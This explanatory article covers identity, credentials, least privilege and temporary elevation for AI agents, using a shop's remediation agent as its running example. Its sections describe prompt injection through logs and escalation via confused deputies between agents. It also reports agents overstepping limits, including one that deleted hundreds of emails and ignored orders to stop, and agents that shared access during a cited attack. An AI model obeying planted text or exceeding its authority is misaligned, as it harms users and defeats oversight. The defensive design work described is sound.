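# Identity and privileges for autonomous AI agents, including temporary emergency authority

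## What do identity and privilege mean for an AI agent?

An AI agent is a language model with software and tools that let it act over many steps, such as searching files, calling other programs or changing settings. Companies connect agents to mailboxes, databases and cloud servers, and each of these systems must accept or refuse the agent's requests. That decision depends mostly on the agent's identity and privileges. An agent identity is a lasting identifier for one deployed agent that systems can verify and that has a named owner. A privilege is permission to perform a given operation on a given resource, such as restarting one server or reading one table.

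Engineers worked out the ideas of identity and privilege decades ago for people sharing a computer, and later applied them to ordinary programs. Now AI agents are making requests too. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, lists privilege first among the security risks of agents. The Centre advises organisations to deploy agents in steps and keep them to low-risk tasks.

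### How a system decides whether to carry out a request

An online shop might run a remediation agent, which diagnoses and repairs faults in running systems. The agent reads the shop's logs (the records each program keeps of its own activity) and can restart the checkout service when it hangs.

Suppose the agent sends a restart request. Lampson (2004), in *Computer Security in the Real World*, describes the standard model of what happens next. A small piece of software, the guard, sits between the request and the service. The guard needs to establish where the request came from, which is authentication, and whether that source may perform this operation on this service, which is authorization. It then records its decision. The record is the audit trail: who did what, when and by whose authority, kept where the agent cannot alter it. (The logs that the agent reads to diagnose faults are a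 different thing, and a much less trustworthy one.)

An agent can pass authentication but fail authorization. If the shop's agent asks to restart checkout, it passes both checks. If it asks to delete the customer database, it passes authentication, since it really is the remediation agent, but fails authorization. Someone who has stolen the agent's password and asks for a restart also passes both, and the audit trail will wrongly attribute the restart to the agent.

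*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975), a tutorial that security engineers still cite, includes two rules for the guard. First, the guard should check every access to every object, and if it stores earlier answers to save time, those answers must be updated when authority changes. Second, the guard should refuse access by default, because a mistake in a list of what is allowed tends to block legitimate access, which users quickly report, while a mistake in a list of what is forbidden tends to let through access that should be refused, which usually goes unnoticed.

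*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, treats a model's decision to use a tool as a proposal that separate software must approve or refuse. It rejects relying on the model to police itself through instructions such as "never touch the database". The paper assumes that models are unreliable judges of their own authority, but not that they are malicious.

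### Credentials, roles and the principle of least privilege

An agent authenticates by presenting a credential, which is a secret, token or certificate that proves its identity or its right to act. (The *Glossary* published by NIST, the US standards institute, defines the word more narrowly, as a record that ties an identity to something its holder controls, and that definition was written with human users in mind.) A token is data that an issuing service gives to a program to present with its requests, often with an expiry time and a list of what the holder may do. The crudest common credential is the static API key, a long secret string that works until somebody changes it. Surapani and colleagues point out that possession of the key is enough, so the receiving system cannot distinguish the intended agent from anyone who has copied it. If a key leaks, the owner needs revocation, which means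 making a credential or privilege unusable before it expires.

A program usually holds its credentials through a service account, which belongs to software rather than a person. Administrators usually define a role, a named bundle of privileges such as "checkout operator", and assign it to accounts instead of attaching privileges one by one. This saves a lot of work, but every account with the role gets all of its privileges, including any it doesn't need.

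Administrator rights are the highest level of privilege, broad enough to change a whole system, including who else may use it. The power to change who has access matters because a user can gain access they don't yet have. Saltzer and Schroeder ask whether there is any way that a user called O'Hara could reach file X. To answer, one has to check O'Hara's current access to X, whether he can change the list of people with access, and whether he can change the list of people who may change that list. An account with administrator rights can nearly always reach the file, even if the lists don't currently grant it access.

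Least privilege is the principle that an agent should hold only the privileges its current work requires. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or error. They also noted that it narrows the search when a privilege is misused, since if only two programs hold that privilege, investigators have only two programs to examine. They offered their design principles as warnings, not absolute rules, so a design that breaks one needs careful review but may be acceptable.

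The opposite is a standing privilege, which an account holds all the time, whether or not it is in use. Lampson explained why standing privileges pile up. People notice at once when too little access stops them working, but they don't notice too much access until there is an audit or an obvious attack, and he thought both hardly ever happened. Corrections therefore nearly always add access. This can happen with any account, but it is especially likely with an agent that somebody deploys quickly to see whether it is useful.

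### The confused deputy

A program can have only the privileges its work requires and still do harm with them on somebody else's behalf. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gives an example, which Hardy calls nearly true, from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. Tymshare also wanted statistics on how people used the compiler, so its engineers gave the compiler permission to write files in its own directory, which held both the statistics file and the billing file. A customer learned the billing file's name and told the compiler to send the debugging output there. The customer had no permission to write to that file, but the operating system checked the compiler's permission and allowed it, so the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

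Hardy considers the obvious patches and finds a problem with each. The compiler could refuse to write outside the customer's own directory, but customers had good reasons to write elsewhere. It could refuse to write to its own home directory, but some people had legitimate access to that. It could refuse to write to the billing file by name, but then someone would have to revise the compiler whenever a new sensitive file appeared. He concludes that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, the customer and Tymshare, and had no way to specify which one it was using for a given write. A confused deputy is a program that is induced to use its authority by someone who lacks that authority.

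His solution was the capability, an unforgeable reference that both names a file and grants permission to use it. The customer would have had to give the compiler a capability for the billing file, but didn't have one.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, a 2026 paper, carries the definition over to agents. Let *R* be the set of permitted pairs of party and resource. An agent acts as a confused deputy when it reaches a resource for a user in the case where

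(user, resource) ∉ *R* but (agent, resource) ∈ *R*.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the example of an employee who asks an agent for everyone's salary. The employee has logged in properly but is not allowed to open the personnel database. The agent is allowed to, because it does administrative work there, so if it answers, the employee has used the agent's access. Stronger authentication would not prevent this, since the employee and the agent are both who they claim to be.

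### Why an agent is not a script with an account

The shop could instead have used a script that restarts checkout after three failed health checks in a row. The script would need a service account with one privilege, which anyone could confirm by reading the code.

Nobody can determine the agent's needs in the same way, because it has a goal, to keep checkout working, and chooses each step based on the result of the last one. Saltzer and Schroeder limit privileges to those necessary to complete the job, which assumes that somebody can say beforehand what the job involves. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST draft, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked the public how to establish least privilege for an agent whose required actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed", but did not offer an answer themselves.

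An agent that chooses its own steps can also cause damage through its own reasoning, without an attacker. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tests agents by giving them false reports that their correct work contains an error. In one test, misleading notes present an unrelated calendar overlap as proof that the agent has double-booked an event. The harmful path is to delete a valid reminder and then, building on that mistake, publish a false cancellation. By contrast, a script that restarts checkout unnecessarily wastes a minute at most.

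*Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) points out that outsiders supply part of the logs an agent reads, even though a log looks like an internal document. When a browser contacts a shop, it sends search terms, form values and a line describing itself, and a faithful log copies these word for word. Any visitor can therefore add a sentence to what the remediation agent reads. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes crafted requests that used this route to steer agents managing IT systems into compromising their own server clusters. A filter that accounted for the structure of the log data stopped those attacks without hurting the agents' normal performance.

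David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, doubts that filters or any other defence can completely prevent prompt injection, in which text that a model should treat as material to work on influences it as an instruction. Databases once had a similar weakness, which programmers fixed by separating commands from data. A language model has no such separation, because everything in front of it is text from which it predicts more text. Hardy's compiler could be repaired, but in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and says its designers should put their effort into ordinary software that limits what it can do.

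He likes a simple rule from an online discussion: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges drop to that party's. The rule works well for an agent that sorts email from strangers, but it is too restrictive for the shop. Strangers can put text in the shop's logs but may not restart checkout, so an agent that read the logs could not restart checkout either, and the shop would have no useful remediation agent. Anyone who wants an agent to make repairs based on logs has to accept some risk that strangers' text will influence it, and decide how much.

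Agents can also start other agents. TechInformed, reporting on the six-agency guidance, notes that some systems create sub-agents for parts of a task without continuous human intervention. Done properly, this is delegation, in which a person or agent passes limited authority to another agent and both are recorded. But narrow privileges for the sub-agent are not enough to prevent misuse. Suppose the shop's agent starts a helper that can only read logs. A line planted in the logs misleads the helper into reporting that checkout needs a restart, and the parent agent, which has the right to restart it, does so. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) describes this as another case of the confused deputy, with a weak agent's forged message in place of the customer's file name.

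Lampson's list of vulnerabilities already included bad instructions to "good but gullible programs", and he warned that the gullibility could cascade through several levels. He advised making such programs prudent, even paranoid. If David C is right, nobody knows how to do that reliably for a language model.

### The night the payments stop

One night, someone sets the limit on connections to a database far too low, and customers can no longer pay. The remediation agent finds the errors in the logs and restarts checkout, but the errors return. It traces them to the connection limit and sends a request to correct it. The database correctly rejects the request because the agent has proved its identity but does not have the privilege to change that setting. The engineer who has that privilege is asleep.

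The shop has three ways to arrange things for a night like this.

It could give the agent permanent administrator rights. Payments would resume in minutes, both on this night and after faults that nobody has foreseen. But the agent would hold the same rights during every run (one execution of the agent on one task), including any in which it reads a planted line in the log. If it misdiagnosed a fault, it could alter any table in the database, and a successful attacker could use it to create accounts that outlast the agent. Microsoft wrote in its July 2026 guidance on agent privileges that the fastest way to create long-term risk is to grant broad administrator roles to unblock a pilot and never revisit them.

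The shop could add no rights at all, so the agent would have to wake the engineer and wait. Nobody could then trick the agent into altering the database, but the shop would lose sales until a person had got up, logged in and understood the problem. The shop would see that cost with every such fault, whereas it wouldn't see the cost of excess privilege until it suffered a huge loss. Lampson's yardstick, the cost of recovering from a loss multiplied by its probability, is the right one for comparing the two, but the shop has a decent estimate of what an hour without payments costs and hardly any idea how likely its agent is to wreck the database. An engineer woken three times in a week may also well paste an administrator password into the agent's settings.

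Or it could use temporary elevation, which grants added privileges for a stated purpose, here correcting one setting, and ends them at a set time. In an emergency the grant may have to bypass the normal approval and be reviewed afterwards, which is known as break-glass access. The agent then holds the dangerous privilege for minutes instead of months. But a person or system still has to decide quickly whether to grant it, relying largely on the agent's own account of logs that outsiders can write to. An attacker who can cause an outage, or make one appear in the logs, may be able to trigger the grant. Microsoft warns that temporary access without an expiry mechanism becomes permanent in practice, but expiry can also cause harm. Saltzer and Schroeder observed in 1975 that withdrawing access from someone in the middle of using it can be severely disruptive. An agent that loses its rights halfway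 through a database repair may leave the shop worse off than the original fault did.

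## What counts as one agent, and how does it prove which one it is?

To let the remediation agent change the database's connection limit, the shop has to add a name to the list of those allowed to change it. "The remediation agent" is not precise enough, because it could mean the agent the shop deployed in March, the version that got a new model last week, or the single run working on tonight's fault.

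### Five things an identifier might name

| What the identifier names | In the shop | When it changes |
|---|---|---|
| The owner | Maria, who leads the platform team | When somebody else takes over responsibility |
| The deployed agent | The remediation agent | Only when a different agent replaces it |
| The version | This model, with these instructions and tools | At every update |
| The run | The investigation that began at 02:00 | Every time |
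| The person it acts for | The engineer who asked for the repair | With each request, and there may be nobody |

The deployed agent's identifier should stay fixed, because access lists and years of audit records refer to it. The shop should record the other four next to it and let them change. A name like "maria-checkout-bot-v3" combines three of them in one string, so it goes out of date as soon as Maria changes jobs or somebody installs version 4.

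Booth and colleagues asked the public whether an agent's identity data should be fixed or should depend on the task. SpruceID's *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026), a reply from a company that builds digital identity software, proposes giving an agent a lasting identity, so that actions can be traced to it, and separate permissions that are granted and removed as the task requires. This approach seems right, and most of the designs below follow it in some form.

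Respondents disagreed about whether to tie an identity to particular machines. SpruceID would anchor it to the agent's hardware, software and organisation, so that people can attribute actions and hold the organisation to account. *Re* (astral100, 2026), a comment whose primary author is an AI agent on the social network Bluesky, proposes an identity that moves with the agent between hosts, so that a hosting company's collapse doesn't erase it. The shop can get most of both benefits by tying the credential to the machine but leaving the machine out of the agent's name. An agent that moves then keeps its name and gets a new credential.

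### A model update, a hundred copies and a helper

Suppose the shop gives the agent a new model. The identifier should stay the same because the agent's job and owner haven't changed, and an engineer investigating a fault in June will want to see what the agent did in May. But the version has to change, and that change should prompt a review of the agent's privileges. Otherwise, the agent's capabilities evolve while its level of trust and authorization stays the same. The Kantara Initiative, an industry group for digital identity, calls this "identity drift", as Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* reports.

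Changing an agent's instructions can matter as much as changing its model. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains a widely used login standard, told NIST that two agents built on the same model may behave in fundamentally different ways in different contexts, and that current systems have no standard way to represent the difference. An attacker can exploit this gap by reusing a trusted agent's identity in an untrusted context.

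A big enough change in what an agent can do makes it a new agent. If the shop wants its remediation agent to start issuing refunds, it should register a separate agent for that, or someone's approval for restarting servers will end up covering refunds too. astral100 goes further and argues that an agent's identity is inseparable from what it can do, so a model that can only read a social network is a different entity from the same model with permission to post and a persistent memory. As a general rule this goes too far, because every new tool would create a new agent and break the history.

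A hundred parallel copies are easier. They are one agent with a hundred runs, and each run needs its own number so that an engineer can tell which of them restarted which server. Ideally each also has its own credential. If all hundred hold the same secret, the shop can't withdraw it from one copy without stopping the other ninety-nine. (Credentials also spread between runs: OpenAI's agents shared access information with one another during their 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which a later section examines.)

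If the agent starts its log-reading helper as a separate program with its own tools, the helper should have its own identifier and a record of which agent started it. But many "sub-agents" are just the same program calling the same model again with a different prompt. Outsiders can't distinguish such a helper from its parent, so giving it a separate name would mean trusting the parent's claim about which of them is acting. An organisation that wants the helper to have narrower privileges than its parent therefore needs to run it in its own container, a sealed-off environment that the platform can recognise.

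### How an agent gets its first credential

A program that keeps its passwords in a vault still needs a password for the vault. Engineers often solve this by pasting a long-lived key into a configuration file. NIST's August 2026 blog post *Back to the Future* lists configuration files, logs and markdown files among the places where such keys are commonly left unprotected.

Attestation removes the need for that first secret. The platform on which a program runs already knows a good deal about it, and can vouch for it. SPIFFE is an open standard for naming running programs and giving them credentials, and SPIRE is software that implements it. For the shop's agent it would work like this:

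1. An administrator registers a rule with the SPIRE server. The rule might be that a program from a container image with a certain fingerprint, running under a certain service account, gets the name `spiffe://shop.example/agent/remediation`.
2. A helper program from SPIRE starts on each machine and proves to the server which machine it is on, for example with a document that the cloud provider has signed. (SPIRE's developers call this helper an "agent" too, though it has nothing to do with AI.)
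3. The remediation agent starts up without any secret and connects to the helper over a channel that exists only inside the machine. The helper asks the operating system which process is at the other end, and asks the container platform which image and service account that process has. It doesn't ask the remediation agent who it is.
4. If the answers match the rule, the helper gives the agent a private key and a certificate with the agent's name in it, which the server has signed. By default the certificate lasts an hour, and the helper replaces it before it runs out.
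5. When the agent connects to another service, it presents the certificate and uses the private key to show that the certificate is its own. The service checks the server's signature, the expiry time and the name.

No person types or stores a password, and a thief who copies the key can use it for an hour at most.

The platform attests only to the program that is running. Most agents send their prompts to a model on another company's computers, which the attestation does not cover. That company can change the model while the container's fingerprint stays the same. Attestation also does not cover the text the agent has read. The remediation agent will still pass every step above after reading a line planted in the logs, because its identity has not changed.

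A hundred copies that match the same rule also get the same name, so the shop has to add its own run numbers. The arrangement also depends on the shop controlling the machine. On a developer's laptop, an agent running under the developer's account looks to the operating system much like any other program the developer opens. NIST warns that agents on local accounts can impersonate their users and that organisations struggle to keep a central register of them.

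### From a name to permission to act

Only the shop's token service should accept the certificate. That service decides what the agent may do at that moment and issues a separate credential granting those privileges. If checkout and the database accepted the certificate directly as permission, every run would hold all the agent's privileges from the moment it started. Keeping identity separate from permission lets the shop add a privilege for ten minutes, or remove one permanently, without changing the agent's identity.

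OAuth is the standard that most websites use when one program wants limited access to somebody's account on another. Its token exchange extension, RFC 8693, lets a program trade one token for another that fits the next step. Suppose an engineer called Ben sees that checkout is failing and tells the remediation agent to restart it. Ben has already logged in, so the software through which he gives the order holds a token for him. The agent sends the token service four things: Ben's token, a token that proves its own identity, the name of the service it wants to reach, and the operation it wants to perform. The token service checks both tokens and decides whether this agent may act for Ben in this way. If so, it signs a new token, whose contents might look like this:

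```json
{
  "iss": "tokens.shop.example",
  "aud": "checkout.shop.example",
  "sub": "ben",
  "act": { "sub": "spiffe://shop.example/agent/remediation" },
  "scope": "restart",
  "run": "r-20261007-0200-17",
  "iat": 1791338400,
  "exp": 1791338700
}
```

The `iss` field names the issuer, and `aud` names the only service that should accept the token. `sub`, the subject, is Ben, and `act`, the actor, is the agent making the request on his behalf. The last two fields are the times of issue and expiry in seconds, five minutes apart. The standard doesn't define a `run` field, so the shop has added its own. Changing any field invalidates the signature.

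If the agent passes the job to a helper, the helper becomes the actor and the parent moves one level down, inside the helper's `act` field. The standard tells services to base their decision on the subject and the current actor, and to treat earlier actors as information only. So the chain is useful for working out afterwards what happened, but it doesn't stop a helper from getting more than its parent had. The token service has to enforce that when it issues the token. (The next section takes up limits on delegated privileges.)

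Two weaknesses remain. First, anyone who copies a plain token like this one can use it until it expires, so NIST recommends an extension called DPoP that ties a token to a private key. In September, NIST (2026) also finalised general guidelines on protecting tokens. Second, RFC 8693 makes the agent's own token optional. A token service can accept Ben's token alone and return one that names only Ben, so a vendor can support token exchange without both names reaching the service.

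### Borrowed, own and combined identities

The simplest arrangement is to let the agent use Ben's login. It needs no setup, and the agent can never do anything that Ben couldn't do himself. This prevents the confused deputy problem from the salary example, because an agent using an employee's login can't show that employee the personnel database.

But the agent can also do everything Ben can, when he may have wanted only a restart. astral100 describes a February 2026 incident in which Meta's director of AI alignment told an agent to confirm before acting on her email. The agent had full permissions on the mailbox and lost the instruction when it compressed its own working memory. It deleted hundreds of messages and ignored her orders to stop, so she had to disconnect the hardware. If the agent was using her login, the records would show that she had deleted the messages herself. NIST calls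 credential sharing a bad idea in all contexts because it destroys accountability. Sharing his login would also let Ben blame the agent for things he did himself.

Giving an agent its own identity makes the records accurate and lets it work when there is no user whose identity it could borrow, as with the remediation agent at three in the morning. But if people give the agent orders, its privileges have to cover whatever any of them might legitimately ask for. It therefore holds more privileges than most of them do, and the database receives only the agent's name, as in the salary example.

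When a request carries both names, the service can insist that both parties have the privilege. In the notation of the earlier definition, it allows the request only if

(user, resource) ∈ *R* and (agent, resource) ∈ *R*.

The employee's request for everyone's salary fails the first condition. A planted instruction to delete the customer database fails the second if the remediation agent isn't allowed to delete it, even if Ben is. Ping Identity, which sells identity software, summarizes the advice as "Delegate, Don't Impersonate".

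The drawback is that every service has to read both names and apply the rule. An older service that reads only `sub` will treat the request as Ben's, and the shop will be using a borrowed identity again without noticing. The token above also has room for only one party, while Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture* points out that one agent may act for several within a single task.

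Even a token with both names doesn't prove that Ben wanted this action. A planted instruction can lead the agent to restart checkout mid-sale, under a valid token, five minutes after Ben asked for something slightly different. In a November 2026 webinar, Marie Eichholtzer of the World Bank rated how well governments' existing systems could answer the questions an agent raises (Biometric Update, *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do*). She rated them strong on authenticating the person who approves an action, partial on establishing on whose behalf the agent acts, and "to be built" on confirming that a specific action falls within the agent's authority.

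The sensible policy for the shop is to use both the person's name and the agent's when a person has asked for the work, and only the agent's name when nobody has. Filling the empty user field with the owner's name to make every record look the same would create a false record, since Maria was asleep. Borrowed logins are hard to justify outside a trial on data that the user could lose without much harm.

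### The NIST project

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds demonstration systems with commercial products, published its concept paper on agent identity on 5 February 2026 and took comments until 2 April. Booth and colleagues proposed applying existing standards to agents, with OAuth and SPIFFE among the candidates. The project would look at how to tell agents from people, authorize them, link them to the users they act for, log their actions, and track where their prompts and data came from. The first phase would cover only agents inside organisations, not external agents from untrusted sources.

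Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity work, told a conference that the centre had received around 650 emails in response, most with dozens of pages attached, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. He said the community was divided between people who want standards to evolve and a smaller group who want a revolution. The centre has since decided to cover consumer agents too. The problem is harder there because an online shop has little control over a visitor's agent and may not be able to tell it from the visitor.

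The August blog post drew on these comments, and in October NIST followed it with ten design tenets. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have an accountable identity that is distinct from the people and systems it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. The tenets also separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet all ten.

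The project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, has a summary of the comments on a new resource hub and invites further feedback on a rolling basis. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that a September 2026 executive order requires federal agencies to use for AI.) *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the notice for a November talk, still described the demonstration as planned. The final product will be a practice guide with build details from NIST's laboratory. NIST has not yet measured how well this architecture works for agents, so the case for it rests on long experience with ordinary software and on reasoning about agents.

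### The argument for decentralized identifiers

Everything so far assumes that one organisation runs the issuer and that the services trust it. That assumption fails when the remediation agent has to open a fault report with the shop's payment provider, which does not recognise the shop's SPIRE server.

A decentralized identifier, or DID, is a name that its holder can prove it owns without an account at any particular company. Anyone can look up the name and find a short document listing the holder's public keys. The agent signs a message with the matching private key, and the other party checks the signature. The agent can also carry a verifiable credential, which is a signed statement about the holder, such as "this agent may file fault reports for the shop". SpruceID argues that OAuth, SPIFFE and similar standards do not fully handle permissions that travel between organisations, chains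 of delegation, or offline checks.

astral100 offers a working example. More than forty autonomous agents on Bluesky's network have DIDs, and they can move to another host without losing their names or their history. Some developers there have also devised a neat check on ownership: the agent publishes a record that names its operator, the operator publishes a matching record, and outsiders trust the claim only if they find both. Either side can end it by deleting its own record.

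The evolutionary camp replies that most of this machinery already exists. NIST regards OAuth, SPIFFE and signed certificates as a critical starting point, and points to newer standards that build on them for agents working across several systems. Two companies that run SPIFFE can also exchange their issuers' public keys and then recognise each other's programs. More fundamentally, a DID proves that someone controls a key, but not that they are the shop or that the shop is honest. Somebody the payment provider trusts still has to vouch for that, and relying on them removes much of the independence. DIDs can also be less decentralized than the name suggests. The kind that most Bluesky accounts use depends on a single directory that Bluesky created.

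Neither side is trying to replace the other inside a company. astral100 considers SPIFFE well suited to enterprise use, and SpruceID presents its credentials as a complement. They disagree about agents with no prior relationship, a case the concept paper originally set aside. Exchanging keys with three or four business partners is less work than adopting a new identity system, but it isn't feasible with thousands of unknown counterparties. The case for portable credentials is strong there, provided that somebody solves the problem of vouching for those counterparties.

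### What agent identity products issue

"Agent identity" on a product page can mean a certificate, a token, an account or a row in a database. Amazon's AgentCore Identity, released in 2025, issues a token that can name both the agent and its user. The agent presents it to a vault, which supplies whatever the outside service accepts, which may be an OAuth token or an API key. In the 2025 preview of Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, each agent had an account but no credential of its own. A parent object called a blueprint held the credential and obtained tokens for all the agents made from it, so anyone who stole the blueprint's credential could act as any of them.

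Other products were at an earlier stage when their makers described them. In July 2025, Outshift by Cisco announced the first release of a framework that assigns, verifies and manages agents' credentials. 1Password was still developing its architecture in April 2026 (DePriest, Wang and Malnick, 2026, *NIST and AI agents*). A developer from Atsign, commenting under NIST's August post, described a design in which each agent creates its own key on the machine where it runs and takes a name under the person or role it works for. The logs then attribute an action to Alice's agent, acting on her authority, rather than to Alice herself.

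In Amazon's design, the token with two names might never leave Amazon's systems. If the vault supplies a plain API key, the outside service receives only that key. A buyer should therefore ask the vendor for a decoded token, then check what the receiving service recorded in its own log.

### Registration, change of owner and retirement

An agent's identity needs a record behind it. ABT Labs, a small research outfit, proposes a registry entry with a unique identifier, a named owner, an accountable executive, a risk tier, the systems and actions the agent may use, and a status (active, suspended or decommissioned). Its strictest and most useful rule is that an agent without an entry gets no credentials. If the issuer enforces this rule, nobody can get an agent working without registering it, so the registry stays complete without relying on people to remember to fill in a form.

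The agent will also have accounts in other companies' systems. Booth and colleagues suggest managing these with SCIM, a standard for creating, updating and removing accounts across many systems. SCIM does not authenticate or authorize the agent.

When Maria leaves, the agent should keep its identifier but get a new owner, and the date of the handover should be recorded. The new owner should review the agent's privileges before accepting them, because he will then be responsible for them. He should also replace any fixed key that Maria could have copied and revoke any permission that lets the agent act in her name. The handover is much harder if the agent's name is under Maria's own account rather than the platform team's.

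Mistakes in retiring an agent are harder to notice. Kantara's list of risks, as reported by Biometric Update, includes identities that outlast their agents and dormant credentials that an attacker can use. To avoid both, the shop should stop the agent's runs, delete its SPIRE rule and remove it from the token service. If the shop forgets the token service, a certificate issued just before the deletion will work for another hour and can obtain one last five-minute token. The agent's API keys at outside companies are worse, since many never expire and the shop has to find and cancel each one. The shop should keep the registry entry, marked as decommissioned, and never reuse the name, because a new agent with that name would inherit any permissions left in place.

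## How narrow can an agent's privileges be while it still does its work?

Once the remediation agent has an identity, the organization has to decide which permissions to grant it, even though nobody knows exactly what the agent will need until it starts looking for the fault.

### Limits by role, by task and by call

A role limit covers everything the agent might do in its job. The shop's remediation role might include reading every service's logs, restarting any service and reading the database's settings. A task limit covers only what one piece of work needs, so for a checkout fault the agent could restart checkout but not the search service. A call limit applies to the details of a single tool request. The shop could cap checkout restarts at three an hour.

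Microsoft advises building roles around the smallest meaningful units of work, such as creating a draft ticket, instead of around teams. It also advises separating the role that gathers evidence from the role that makes repairs. According to its guidance, a team usually starts by giving an agent a broad read-only role to report problems. When somebody later wants the agent to fix the problems too, the team adds write access without redesigning the role.

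Microsoft also wants every service to recheck the agent's role and scope on each call instead of relying on the software that coordinates the agent. A list of approved tools inside that software is useful, but an agent that can run commands on its machine may be able to reach the same services without them.

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a companion report to the Singapore Consensus on AI safety research, say that under least privilege an agent's access should change as its task changes, with explicit authorization for any increase. They found that official guidance from several countries agrees on the principle, and that China's industry ministry tells organisations not to let agents use administrator privileges at all. In their division of the work, the agent's developer builds the checks that run before each tool call, the deploying organisation decides when the agent must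 ask for permission again, and the cloud platform supplies an isolated place to run it.

Common practice is far from this. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives the example of a coding assistant that connects to GitHub with an older type of access token. The assistant can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository its user can reach. To summarise the open issues in one repository, it needs two read-only tools. A narrower token would be enough for that job, but the next might be to repair code, and the one after that might involve another repository.

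### Every limit has to agree

An agent should be able to do something only if all the limits on it allow it. In symbols,

effective privileges = role ∩ task ∩ policy ∩ person,

where ∩ means "what these sets have in common". The last set contains the rights of the person the agent is acting for, if there is one.

Suppose Ben, who works on checkout, asks the agent to find out why it is failing and get it working again.

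| Privilege | Role | Task | Policy | Ben | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read checkout's logs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Restart checkout | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Restart the search service | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Refused |
| Read the database's settings | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Refused |
| Read customers' orders | No | No | Yes | Yes | Refused |
| Send logs to the payment provider | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Refused |
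| Change the connection limit | No | Yes | Yes | No | Refused |

Ben can read customers' orders, but the agent can't read them for him because its own role excludes them. The agent can normally read the database's settings, but not when it is working for Ben, who has no access to them.

If an alarm had started the run instead of Ben, the agent could read the settings, because no person's permissions would limit it. The token service has to leave the person's permissions out of the formula in that case, since treating them as an empty set would make it refuse every request. It also has to check for itself what started the run, or the agent could escape Ben's limits by not mentioning him.

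The task requires changing the connection limit and the policy permits the change, but the agent's role doesn't include the privilege to make it. The agent can't gain that privilege through any argument about the task. Someone with authority over the role has to add it, perhaps for only a few minutes, which a later section covers.

Combining limits this way removes any privilege that even one of them omits. Each added limit therefore makes the agent less likely to keep a privilege it doesn't need, but more likely to lose one it does need and be unable to do its work.

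### Passing privileges to a sub-agent

When the remediation agent starts a helper, the parent's effective privileges become the outer limit:

helper's privileges = parent's privileges ∩ helper's role ∩ helper's task ∩ policy.

Ben's rights are already part of the parent's set, so they carry over. The helper can receive fewer rights than its parent but never more, and the same is true of any helper it starts.

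Suppose the helper's role allows it to read the logs of any service in the shop. Its parent, working for Ben on the checkout fault, can read checkout's logs and restart checkout. The helper can then read only checkout's logs. It can't restart anything because its role doesn't include restarts, and it can't read the search service's logs because its parent doesn't have that privilege for this task.

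The rule is inconvenient when the second agent is a specialist. The shop might have a database agent whose job includes changing the connection limit. If the remediation agent passes the repair to it, the formula doesn't allow the database agent to make the change, because the remediation agent has no right to make it either. But if the specialist could use its own privileges whenever another agent asked, an agent could get around its own limits by asking. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows this in a household system. A search agent from an untrusted source had no access to the front door, but it asked a trusted smart-lock agent to open it, and the smart-lock agent did.

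The shop can still use its specialist database agent if it treats the message as a request for new work. The database agent would act under its own name and privileges, but only after a person, or a fixed rule outside both agents, had approved the change. This takes longer than delegation, but it prevents one agent from changing the database just by messaging another.

### Can software work out what a task needs?

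A person can write the shop's roles and policies and revise them a few times a year, but tasks arrive all day. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested whether a small language model could work out the privileges for each task from the wording of the request.

The test used 600 synthetic requests from staff at an invented company with six departments. Each request was labelled with the fewest permissions it needed, out of fifteen, such as reading a database or sending email outside the company. Noyan trained RoBERTa-large, a very small model by current standards, on 500 of the requests and tested it on the other 100. Each permission was worth one to three points according to its risk, and all fifteen together came to 31 points. Noyan then compared five ways of granting permissions.

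| What the agent receives | Risk points removed | Requests missing a needed permission |
|---|---|---|
| All fifteen permissions | 0% | 0% |
| The department's role | 27.9% | 2% |
| The model's selection | 84.2% | 21% |
| Only what role and model both allow | 84.4% | 23% |
| The same, minus combinations that policy forbids | 84.4% | 23% |

Selecting permissions by task removed about three times as much risk as selecting them by role. But the measure counts every permission removed, including those the agent needed, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%. Adding the role limit to the model's selection raised the score by 0.2 percentage points, entirely because of two requests where it removed permissions the task required.

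After the model's selection, an average request still had about 4.9 of the 31 points, and only about half a point of that was more than the work needed. The bigger problem was that a fifth of requests had lost access they needed.

Before running the experiment, Noyan set two conditions for real use: fewer than 10% of requests could lack a needed permission, and precision, the share of granted permissions that were correct, had to average at least 0.90. None of the settings tested met both. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, given six examples and no special training, left only 11% of requests without a needed permission at its main setting, but it granted unneeded permissions on 42% of requests, compared with 23% for RoBERTa-large at the same setting. Noyan attributes most of the remaining errors to coarse permissions. "Read the database", for example, covers both harmless and sensitive data,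 so a model can't grant access to the harmless data alone.

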